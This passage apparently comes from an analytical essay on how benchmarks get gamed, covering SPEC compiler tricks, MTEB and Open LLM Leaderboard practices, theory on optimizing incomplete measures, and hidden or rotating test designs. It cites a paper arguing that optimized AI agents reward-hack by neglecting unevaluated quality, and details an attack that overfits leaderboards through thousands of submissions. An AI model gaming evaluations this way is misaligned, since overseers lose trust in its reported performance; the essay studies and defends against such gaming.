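The first suite included matrix300, a program that did nothing but multiply matrices. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, the program spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code, and several companies bought or developed special compiler technology to speed that line up. With the improved compiler, matrix300 ran 730 times as fast on one IBM computer as on the reference machine, while other programs ran 30 to 140 times as fast. The new compiler hardly changed the speed of eight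 of the ten programs. SPEC had included matrix300 to test a computer's memory, but the optimization rearranged the calculation so that it seldom needed the main memory. SPEC dropped the program in 1992.

In January 1996 Intel (1996) admitted that it had overstated its processors' scores on the 1992 whole-number suite by about 10%. Its competitor Motorola had discovered the error, according to Down To Earth's *A slip of speed* (1996). Intel blamed a bug in a test version of its compiler. An optimization for eqntott, one of the six programs, had raised the total by 15% to 18%, far more than Intel expected. Intel had included some eqntott optimizations because other manufacturers were already using them and it wanted a fair comparison. This resembles the contest that Chen and colleagues describe, in which each developer prepares for the test because its rivals do.

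The anomaly was visible in a December 1995 report from SPEC, in which a Pentium Pro computer scored 733 on eqntott and between 170 and 322 on four of the other five programs. It scored even higher, 768, on the remaining one, a spreadsheet called sc, but high scores on sc have a more innocent explanation. SPEC had clarified that manufacturers could send the spreadsheet's output to a disk instead of the screen. *SPEC Changes Rules, Results Inflate* reports that this raised the sc score of Intel's earlier Pentium by 92% and its total score by about 12%, although the processor was the same. Because there were only six programs, a change in the test procedure for one of them could look like a substantial improvement in hardware.

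The suite for calculations with fractions had 14 programs by 2000, but this did not prevent the largest rise in the table. McCalpin (2003), in *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark*, pointed out that the results for a Sun computer listed a new compiler setting, which made the program swim run 4.6 times as fast. Sun's compiler had already made another program, art, run 7.1 times as fast. Together, the two speedups raised the suite's overall score by a factor of 1.28, the fourteenth root of 7.1 × 4.6. McCalpin, an engineer at Sun's competitor IBM, considered the new optimization mathematically valid but expected it to fail on slightly different source code.

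In the most recent case, SPEC ruled in 2024 that certain versions of Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a program that converts documents from one format to another. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that the ruling affected more than 2,600 results, and cites an estimate by the website Phoronix that the optimization could add 9% to the total.

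In a January 2023 test published by SPEC (2023), a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server scored 831 on xalancbmk and 428 overall. If the optimization raised the overall score by the full 9%, the server would have scored about 350 on xalancbmk and about 393 overall without it.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared the results of two servers. One was tested with the affected compiler. The other had a newer, faster processor of nearly the same design and was tested with a compiler that lacked the optimization. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but much slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways, but a drop on only one program is hard to explain by anything except the compiler. The comparison was possible because SPEC publishes a score for each program as well as the totals.

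### How SPEC responded

SPEC has mostly relied on rules and on the choice of programs. Under its run rules for the 2017 suites (SPEC, 2020), an optimization must also speed up programs outside the battery, and manufacturers must not use settings that refer to a benchmark's files or routines by name. SPEC can demand new tests or remove a program. Other members, rather than independent auditors, review results before SPEC publishes them, and they have a commercial interest in finding their competitors' tricks.

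SPEC also requires a "base" score, for which a manufacturer must use the same compiler settings for all the programs in a suite. A manufacturer may add a "peak" score with different settings for each program. The base requirement limits tuning through compiler settings, but a compiler can still contain a special optimization for one program and apply it under the common settings. Intel's Pentium Pro had the same high base and peak scores on eqntott in its 1995 result, and the server scored 831 on xalancbmk under both.

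SPEC added a note to the xalancbmk results and refused to publish new ones that used the optimization. It left the old scores unchanged in its database. The 2026 suites no longer contain xalancbmk, and their designers tried to make the remaining programs harder to speed up through narrow tuning. Madhav and colleagues explain that they avoided programs that, like matrix300, spend most of their time in a few routines. They excluded llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary processors, partly because the version they had adapted for the suite spent 95% of its time in one inefficient loop. This made the battery more resistant to narrow tuning but left out a kind of software that has become important.

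The designers also gave more of the programs several different inputs. If a program takes equally long on three inputs and a trick doubles its speed on one of them, the program becomes only 1.2 times as fast. That raises the overall score of a 14-program suite by 1.3%, compared with 5.1% if the trick works on all three inputs. A single program can therefore be broad or narrow too, and varying the inputs may offer as much protection as adding programs.

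A large gain on one program doesn't prove that developers used a trick that works only on that program. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) tested the chess program Stockfish with a standard compiler setting that allows the compiler to use all of a processor's instructions. The time for one of its three inputs fell by about a tenth, but the times for the two that use a neural network fell by more than half. The program's score rose from 6.4 to 12, which would raise the overall score of a 14-program suite by 4.6% even if no other program became faster. Any programmer can use the same setting on other software, so it isn't such a trick. Reviewers have to check whether an optimization works on other programs, because they can't determine that from the size of the gain.

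### Whether tuning became more general

If breadth works as SPEC hopes, manufacturers should have shifted from finding tricks for individual programs to improving their compilers in general. The documented cases provide little support for this. A trick for one program added about 25% to the overall score in 1991 and about 9% in 2022, but both suites had ten programs, so breadth cannot explain the decline. The gain was smaller in 2022 because the trick made its program 2.4 times as fast, compared with nine times in 1991. SPEC's move away from tiny programs such as matrix300 may be the main reason for the smaller speedup.

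The integer suite's growth to 14 programs would have reduced the xalancbmk optimization's gain from 9% to 6.3%. Manufacturers might still find a 6.3% gain worth pursuing when competing processors are similar in speed.

Using separate settings for each program made the peak score 6.7% higher than the base score for the Pentium Pro in 1995, and 2.6% higher for the 2023 server. Perhaps compilers had become better at handling different programs with the same settings. But these are two results from different companies, and hidden optimizations for single programs raise both base and peak scores, so the comparison doesn't show how common such optimizations were.

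It is often hard to tell whether an optimization is general. *Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?* (McCalpin, 2001) describes how SPEC changed the program swim for its 2000 suite. In the earlier version, a short check on the results ran once every 800 steps, so its efficiency hardly mattered. In the new version, the check ran at every step, and SPEC had added a line of code that prevented many compilers from rearranging it. This at least halved the program's speed on many computers. A customer could easily have corrected the code, but the rules prohibited changes, so IBM paid its compiler team to make the compiler recognize the pattern.

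The optimization did improve the compiler, but few programs outside SPEC may have needed it. McCalpin asks how many variations of the line a compiler would have to handle before the optimization counted as general. It is similarly hard to decide whether training an AI model on a benchmark's task counts as a general improvement, since the training may help with some other tasks but not with most.

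Even optimizations that work on the entire suite may not help customers much. McCalpin reviewed its 14 floating-point programs and concluded that at least six did not represent what people were buying computers to run. Testing whether tuning has become more general would require comparing how much compilers from successive years speed up SPEC's programs and unrelated software. If the two gains grew closer as the suites expanded, the case for breadth would be stronger.

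### MTEB and private datasets

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so a computer can find texts with similar meanings by comparing the numbers. Search systems use these models, and so do chatbots that look up information in a company's documents. Muennighoff and colleagues launched the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) in 2022 because earlier tests concentrated on search. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025), the benchmark was intended to cover a broad range of embedding tasks. The first version had 58 datasets, including some for classifying texts and sorting them into groups.

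This makes MTEB several times broader than any SPEC suite, but it hasn't stopped developers from training on its tasks. Many of the datasets come with public training examples, which developers can add to their training data. A single training run can include examples from dozens of datasets, so the work doesn't grow in proportion to their number, whereas targeting another SPEC program may require new compiler engineering. The 1/N rule describes how much one component can add to the total, but that limit offers little protection when a developer can prepare for most of the components at once.

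MTEB's maintainers responded with labels instead of a ban. For each model, the leaderboard shows the share of a battery's tasks that the developer didn't use in training. The model is labeled "zero-shot" on those tasks. Users can then see whether one model was trained on tasks that another wasn't. However, the labels depend on what developers disclose. A developer can also train on artificial questions written in the style of a dataset without using the dataset itself, which would make the comparison unfair even though the label was accurate.

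In October 2025, Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* announced a battery for search tasks that combines open datasets with private ones. The announcement argues that existing benchmarks struggle to measure how well models generalize, so the organizers kept some of the test material from developers instead of only adding more public datasets.

A lower score on the private datasets doesn't prove that a developer targeted the open ones, because the private datasets may be harder. Comparing the drops of several models is more informative. Suppose one model scores 70 on the open datasets and 62 on the private ones, while another scores 66 and 64. If difficulty were the only cause, both models should lose about the same amount. The first model's extra loss of six points suggests that preparation helped it on the open datasets, though it could also be weaker on the subjects of the private ones. The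 first model ranks higher on the open datasets but lower on the private ones, and that reversal matters more to a user than the exact size of the gap.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested language models under the same conditions and ranked them by their average score. By the end of the leaderboard's first version, its battery had six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. Fourrier, who leads Hugging Face's evaluation work, says the leaderboard tested a total of 11,000 models in two years.

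Most of these were variants of a much smaller number of original models. Some people fine-tuned an existing model, and others merged several by combining their parameters, for example by averaging them. Merging requires no further training, so one person could make many candidates with little computing power. A merged model can also inherit the test preparation of its source models, even if the person who merged them is unaware of it. In the leaderboard data that Gordienko and colleagues used, each account had submitted about six models on average.

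With so many entries, chance alone can decide which model comes first. Suppose 1,000 variants are equally good and the error on each component has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors on the six components are independent, the limit that Afrin and Shihab derived implies that the highest average overstates that variant's quality by at most 7.6 points. With 60 components instead of the leaderboard's six, the limit would be 2.4 points, so a broader battery would have reduced this problem.

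In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six components with a harder set of six. The best models were close to the maximum score on some of the old tests, and there were signs of test leakage. dataku's *The LLM leaderboard is dead, long live the leaderboard* lists some of the substitutions, such as MMLU-Pro for MMLU and IFEval (a test of following instructions) for HellaSwag.

A scoring fault then showed how much a single component could affect the overall ranking. tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how Hugging Face discovered in February 2025 that its software had rejected some correct answers to MATH-Hard, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, because of their format. After Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models, the average MATH-Hard score rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

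In a plain average of six components, a rise of 4.66 points on one adds only about 0.8 points to the total. But some models gained far more than others, and scores were so close together that a small change could move a model up hundreds of places. The developers had done nothing to cause this, but one who had deliberately adapted a model's answer format to the faulty software could have gained as many places without improving the model's mathematics.

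Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in 2025. By then it had changed the tests, scoring software and rules for displaying models, but it had never tried a much broader battery. The leaderboard's history therefore shows what can happen to a small battery with thousands of entrants, but not whether a larger one would have fared better.

### When developers choose the battery

SPEC, MTEB and the Open LLM Leaderboard each specified which tests counted, but an AI company that announces a new model usually chooses its own. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) found that 63.2% of the benchmarks that builders highlighted were used by only one builder. A results table that looks like a broad battery may therefore consist mostly of benchmarks missing from a competitor's table.

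There can be good reasons for this. A company that sells a coding assistant will naturally report more programming tests, and a new ability may need a benchmark that nobody else has adopted. Still, the 63.2% shows that outsiders often can't compare companies on the same tests, which was the problem HELM set out to solve. It doesn't show how many benchmarks companies ran but left out because the results were disappointing.

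A developer who picks the tests after seeing the results can undo the benefit of breadth. Suppose 60 benchmarks are available and the error on each has a standard deviation of 5 points. On a fixed battery of 20, independent errors would mostly cancel, and the average would typically be off by about 1.1 points. But if a developer ran all 60 and reported the 20 with the most favorable errors, the average would be about 5.5 points too high. Reporting the best 200 out of 600 would inflate it by the same amount, because errors selected for being favorable don't cancel, however many are averaged.

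In practice a developer can't tell the errors apart from the model's real strengths, so it would more likely choose the tests on which the model beats its rivals. Some of those wins would come from real differences, but the average would still reflect what the model does best more than what it can do in general.

SPEC avoids part of this problem by requiring manufacturers to run every program in a suite before they publish an official total. But Madhav and colleagues note that academic researchers have often used only some of SPEC's programs, sometimes mixed with others, without a clear justification. That makes studies hard to compare, and SPEC hoped a more varied suite would give researchers less reason to select programs this way.

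Developers can also choose among versions of a model, or among ways of running a test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues, who reported that companies had privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called LM Arena, and published only the best result. The paper also cites a study in which accuracy varied by 76 percentage points when only the prompt format changed. A fixed list of tasks gives limited protection if each developer can choose the most favorable settings for running them.

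One remedy is to average over several prompts and, where AI models do the grading, over several graders. Messing found that this reduced the range available for gaming by about 43%. In a related analysis of safety tests, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the ratings and prompt wording for less than 0.5%, so adding a second grader would help much more than adding a second prompt. On MMLU, which has an answer key instead of AI graders, most of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions helped most.

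Agent benchmarks can also share errors through the program that gives an agent its instructions and tools and keeps it going from one step to the next. Messing treats changing this program like changing the prompt, because it can alter the results. If several benchmarks use the same program or check answers in the same way, one weakness can affect them all. If a developer picked three of them for an announcement, what look like three separate successes might be only one.

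### Comparing the cases

The broadest of these batteries was not the least targeted. MTEB had dozens of datasets, yet training on its tasks became so common that the maintainers introduced labels for it. The four cases of cracking in SPEC are years apart, though the suites involved had only six to 14 programs. The effort required may matter far more than the number of components, since cracking a SPEC program took skilled compiler engineers, while a developer of embedding models could download the practice material.

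The organizers also never changed breadth alone. When SPEC expanded to 52 benchmarks, it also replaced many programs, added inputs and avoided programs with a single dominant loop. If manufacturers crack fewer of the new programs over the next decade, any of these changes could be responsible. Hugging Face changed the content of the Open LLM Leaderboard but kept six components, so that comparison can't show the effect of breadth either.

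Breadth may also affect whether tricks are detected. Competitors have a strong reason to investigate a trick that adds 25% to a rival's total, but they may overlook one that adds 1%. A broad battery could therefore have fewer known cases either because developers target it less or because each trick adds too little to attract attention. SPEC publishes every component score, which makes small tricks easier to find, but Intel's compiler had still produced more than 2,000 affected results before SPEC added its note.

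To isolate the effect of breadth, organizers would need to have similar developers compete on batteries of different sizes, with the same kinds of tasks, rules and rewards, and then test all the models on tasks outside the batteries. None of the competitions described here came close to this design. The Apple experiment with one to 39 target benchmarks varied the number of targets while holding the method fixed, but the researchers were choosing training data for their own models, not competing against other developers.

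## What a battery leaves out, and whether hidden or changing tasks help

A battery can only reward work on the tasks it contains. Nobody has a complete list of what matters, so every real battery leaves something out, contrary to the coverage premise that its tasks represent everything that matters. As developers optimize for the battery, performance on the omitted tasks may improve, stay the same or get worse.

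### When measured and omitted qualities compete

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that optimizing an incomplete measure can leave people worse off than before. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but a shared constraint, such as a limited budget, keeps them from all being high at once. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the measure includes only some of the attributes.

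Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on a measured attribute and get a higher score, so the optimization would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the system starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16. If the measure includes only revenue and engagement, optimizing it can at first raise the total to 20, with all four values at 5. But further optimization raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, until revenue and engagement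 are at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at zero, for a total of 14.1.

A broader measure does better in this example. When it includes three of the four attributes, the final total is 17.3, so optimization now leaves the designer better off than at the start. The omitted attribute still falls to zero.

The second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed measure that omits an attribute eventually makes people worse off overall, with no limit on how much worse. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, so that gains in one attribute can't make up for endless losses in another. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

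If a battery omits poetry, the worst outcome is a model that can't write poems, because a benchmark score can't fall below zero. The second theorem is more relevant to omitted qualities such as safety, because an unsafe model can do much more harm than a useless one.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI agents. They prove from five assumptions that an optimized agent puts too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. They also argue that coverage shrinks toward zero as agents get more tools, because the ways of combining tools multiply faster than evaluators can add tests. Going from 10 tools to 100, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950.

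### When omitted tasks improve too

These results depend on measured qualities improving at the expense of omitted ones. Suppose a battery tests a model's reading of medical records but not of contracts. If both tasks rely on the same reading skill, the developer can't free up resources by making the model worse at contracts, and practice with medical records may improve both. A more efficient training method can also improve every skill at once, because it achieves more with the same resources.

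In the Apple experiment on training data, the model aimed at ten benchmarks fell behind on 39 others, while the model aimed at the 39 also improved on the ten. Leaving tasks out of a battery therefore doesn't always hurt performance on them, but a developer has to test some of them to find out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies, one of which is to forbid the optimizer from changing the attributes that the measure omits, so that any gain in the measure is a real gain. A developer could approximate this by checking that a new model hasn't become worse at other tasks, but would have to know which tasks to check.

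The other remedy is to change the measure regularly. If the optimizer wastes nothing and the measure always contains the attributes where a little more would help most, each small step is an improvement. In the recommendation example, the designer was right to measure revenue and engagement at first, because they were low, but should have changed the measure when all four values reached 5.

### What a published list can't guarantee

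*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) applies this problem to benchmarks. It distinguishes the full set of tasks that matter, the tasks the evaluator knows about and the tasks the developer knows about. Developers often have private benchmarks, so they may know of important tasks that the evaluator has never considered. There may also be tasks that neither side knows about. The goal is average performance over the full set, weighted by each task's importance to society.

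Truong and colleagues study a setting in which an evaluator announces the rules, a developer builds a model to maximize its expected score, and the evaluator then tests it. They prove that if the evaluator doesn't know every task, no published, fixed set of tests can guarantee the best model for society, whatever weights or other method the evaluator uses to combine the scores.

The proof starts with any model that does not get the top score on the published tests. It assumes that the full set contains one more task, at which this model excels and which matters enough to outweigh everything else. The model is then the best one for society, but the developer has no reason to build it. For example, if a battery tests mathematics and programming, model A might score 90 on both and model B 80 on both. On an omitted task, legal advice, A scores 20 and B scores 90. If all three tasks are equally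 important, B is better on average, by 83 to 67, but the developer releases A.

The theorem shows only that a fixed battery can fail. If A had also been better at legal advice, the published tests would have led to the right choice. The proof uses a missing task chosen to make the battery fail, but the tasks that real batteries leave out may be more like the ones they include.

In an appendix, Truong and colleagues make this more precise by describing each task as a list of the skills it requires. The more similar two tasks' lists are, the less a model's scores on them can differ. An evaluator may therefore need to cover every important skill rather than every task. That is much less work, but it is still difficult because studies disagree about how many separate abilities benchmarks measure.

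### Drawing tests from a hidden list

An evaluator could keep its list of tasks secret and draw one at random after the developer has finished the model. Truong and colleagues show that the developer's best strategy is then to maximize the model's average performance over all the tasks the developer knows, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is to appear. If the developer thinks the evaluator might test legal advice, it prepares for that, even if the evaluator has never thought of testing it.

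In this model, the benefit comes from hiding the list, not from the random draw. If the developer knew the list, its expected score from a random draw would be its average over the list, so it would prepare as it would for a published battery.

The loss to society depends on how far the developer's guesses are from the tasks' real importance. Truong and colleagues prove that:

loss ≤ 4 × B × TV

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. It ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Suppose three tasks deserve weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the developer guesses 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance is 0.1. If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.4.

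This guarantee is loose. A slightly more careful proof halves the limit to 0.2, but even this tighter limit is uninformative once the distance reaches 0.5, because the loss can't exceed 1.

Secrecy can also backfire when the evaluator knows more than the developer expects. If an evaluator cares about rare languages but the developer expects only English tasks, publishing the task list would encourage work on rare languages and hiding it would not. The argument for secrecy works best when developers are well informed and expect the evaluator to be well informed too.

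Truong and colleagues assume that developers want the highest expected score, but a leaderboard may mainly reward first place, which can favor specialization. Suppose the evaluator draws one of ten possible tasks, and the leading model scores 70 on each. A rival that scores 68 on all of them never wins. If its developer instead specializes it to score 80 on one task and 65 on the rest, its average falls to 66.5, but it wins whenever the evaluator draws its best task. Drawing five tasks and averaging the scores would remove this incentive, because the specialized model could then average at most 68.

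Using unpredictability to encourage broad preparation is an old idea. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of a subject their exam would cover. They also cite American law schools, which responded to a published ranking formula by cutting full-time places to raise their students' median test scores.

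Ederer and colleagues studied a worker with two tasks who finds one of them easier, where the employer doesn't know which. After the worker has decided how to divide the effort, the employer randomly chooses which task to pay more for. A worker who dislikes risk then works on both tasks as insurance. Choosing at random can be better for the employer than any published pay formula of the same simple type, especially when the worker's preference is weak and the employer needs both tasks done. But a published formula is better if the worker hardly minds risk or the employer doesn't much need a balance between the tasks, because the employer has to pay workers extra to accept the uncertainty. AI companies already making very large bets may not dislike risk enough for this insurance to matter to them.

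### How repeated tests reveal the list

A single random task gives a very noisy ranking. Suppose one model is 2 points better than another on average, but the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. The better model scores higher on a one-task test only about 58% of the time, compared with about 84% for 25 tasks and 98% for 100.

But if developers see the tasks after each round, they also learn more from a larger test about what the evaluator tends to choose. In the model by Truong and colleagues, a developer's expectations combine its original beliefs with the tasks it has seen. After seeing m tasks from a universe of N, the developer gives the observed tasks a weight of m / (m + N). With 400 possible tasks, this weight reaches 50% after 16 rounds of 25 tasks, but only about 4% after 16 rounds of one task.

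New questions don't stop developers from learning which kinds of task a battery tests if those kinds stay the same. Even if the maintainers replaced every mathematics problem each month, developers could still learn that the battery tests a lot of mathematics and no law.

To restore the incentive, the evaluator has to change the kinds of tasks it tests. Truong and colleagues model an evaluator that finds one underrepresented area each round and gives a fixed share of the battery to tasks near it. If that share is 10%, the original selection makes up only 12% of the battery after 20 rounds. Some error remains because each correction covers only a limited area, but the battery the developer learns about increasingly reflects what matters.

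The evaluator still has to find the gaps. Truong and colleagues suggest using failure reports, coverage audits and comparisons of rankings on different sets of tests. In one version of their model, users complain more often about more serious failures. Real complaints may be less representative, because people whose language an AI model handles badly may stop using it without telling anyone. The largest gaps could therefore produce few complaints.

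### A simulation based on MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation using 48 models' answers to 13,542 MMLU-Pro questions. They fitted a statistical model with eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew about only four of the skills, so it could use only the 90 tasks that required no other skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight.

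When the evaluator published its tests, the developer concentrated on the four known skills, and publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't solve the problem. When the evaluator hid the tests, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks of its own came close to the best possible result. A developer with narrower knowledge did worse, because even when tests are hidden, developers can't prepare for skills they don't know about.

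The researchers also simulated 200 rounds of testing. Without corrections, the developer's choices moved steadily further from what society needed, and faster when each round revealed more tasks. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues describe as the default for many benchmarks. They note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year.

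The simulation shows how the theory works with skills estimated from real data, but no developer took part. It also fixes capacity, so work on one skill leaves less for others, and general improvement can't raise scores on the omitted tasks. Because every task came from a multiple-choice benchmark, the simulation can't show whether hidden tasks would stop a developer from practicing a shared format.

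The researchers' formula for the best number of tasks per round was only roughly right. With slow corrections it gave about 10, but 3 worked best in the simulation. With faster corrections it gave about 12 and 34 worked best, although a wide range did nearly as well.

### Private tests can reward the wrong skills

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI companies, funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers. For 40 simulated months, the companies invested in six capabilities while an evaluator scored them on up to 13 benchmarks. Language models made the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders in some runs, and fixed rules did in others.

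The researchers compared each benchmark's score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it best matched. When language models made the decisions, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gaps changed because the private tests weighted the six capabilities differently. The clinical benchmark mainly measured knowledge, but its private version weighted reasoning more heavily, and the simulated companies were stronger at reasoning. A model that scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning would get 57 overall if knowledge counted for 65% of the score and reasoning for 35%. With equal weights it would get 60, although it would be no better at medicine.

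Private tests with exactly the same weights as the public ones had no consistent effect on the gap. In the runs with fixed rules, more than 90% of the change came from scoring the same capabilities differently, and the companies' capabilities hardly changed. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about the main claim of *Strategic Evaluation*, that secrecy encourages broader work. It does show that an evaluator has to check what a private test measures, because such a test may match users' needs less well than the public test it replaces.

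Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, not forecasts, and did not check whether real private benchmarks shift weights in this way. When they considered only the satisfaction of customers with a strong interest in safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed from narrowing to widening or the reverse.

### The cost of reporting many scores

Developers can learn something about a hidden test's questions from its published scores. They can submit many versions of a model, keep the changes that raise the score, and gradually fit the model to the quirks of that test. Publishing only a single overall score, and only when it clearly beats the previous record, limits this because developers then learn nothing from most submissions.

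A broad battery makes this protection harder to keep up. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, consider a leaderboard where users can weight the components however they like. Many more submissions can now be the best by some weighting, so the leaderboard reveals more. The researchers worked out how many test questions an evaluator needs to keep the best scores accurate after k submissions, in the worst case and for a fixed level of accuracy:

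- With a fixed number of components, the requirement grows in proportion to log k.
- Once the number of components exceeds a constant times log k, it grows in proportion to √k.

Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but makes √k about 32 times as large. Between the log k and √k cases, the requirement grows exponentially with the number of components. In batteries with enough components, the √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner for each weighting, without scores. But if users can compare models on only one component at a time, the requirement reaches √k only when the battery has roughly as many components as there are submissions.

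Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real batteries, using five to ten components of each. They created thousands of artificial models, each of which used a random rule to choose which of two existing models would answer each question. They used the leaderboard's feedback to choose which rules to keep, then combined those rules by majority vote. The table shows how often the combined model came first on the test questions but not on fresh ones.

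| Battery | Feedback on each component | Feedback on the overall score only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |

In both cases the leaderboard withheld most results. It showed component scores only for submissions that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every component, and overall scores only for new records. The combined model did not come first on the fresh questions in any of the 250 trials per battery.

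The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an evaluator would normally accept from one developer. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. An evaluator can reduce the risk by limiting submissions or by reporting only larger improvements, though a high threshold also hides real progress. When an improvement on HELM Capabilities had to exceed half a point to count, false wins fell to 67% with component scores and 8% with overall scores.

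Component scores are also useful. Scores for individual programs in SPEC CPU made it possible to spot Intel's special treatment of one of them, xalancbmk, and users need component scores to find a model that suits their work. One compromise is to publish detailed scores only after a test is retired, when they can no longer help anyone prepare for it.

### Secrecy and accountability

When a test is hidden, outsiders can't check it for errors. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes how researchers corrected errors in the public benchmark GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B had made the same number of mistakes on the original, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. If GSM8K had been private, only its owners could have found the errors.

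The problem with public questions is that models can score higher on them than on similar new ones. In another experiment that Cruz and Aji cite, researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. RTEB mixes open and private datasets to try to get some of the benefits of both, but outsiders still can't inspect the private part.

Cruz and Aji propose making the secrecy temporary. Organizers would publish the rules in advance but keep the questions, and even the types of task, secret. They would also publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted test, so that anyone could later confirm that they hadn't changed it. Developers would submit a final version of each model before the test, and the organizers would run all the models under the same conditions, then release the questions and the scoring code.

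Testing models on new tasks at each event would prevent developers from tuning a model to the questions or choosing the best of many scores. The results would still be noisy if an event had few tasks. The organizers would also have to keep producing new tasks, and after several events developers might learn what kinds of task the organizers prefer. Companies that run their own models might see the questions during the test, so the organizers would have to trust them not to change the model.

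Temporary secrecy doesn't suit a leaderboard that has to test new models every week. For such leaderboards, Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, recommend hiding the current questions but publishing who writes them, by what method, and how the evaluator checks for leakage. They also want evaluators to be independent of the companies they test. Their mathematical model favors this arrangement largely because they assume that revealing questions makes a test less valid and revealing procedures makes it more valid. The recommendation is still sensible, since the procedures give developers less to train on than the questions would.

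All of these arrangements require a steady supply of new tasks, and difficult ones are expensive. Esposito and Zhang examined pay on micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and test AI. The premium people earned over their ordinary jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. An evaluator that can afford 60 new tasks a year could replace all of a 60-task battery each year, or a tenth of a 600-task battery. The larger battery covers more at once, but its gaps take longer to correct and developers have longer to learn what it contains.
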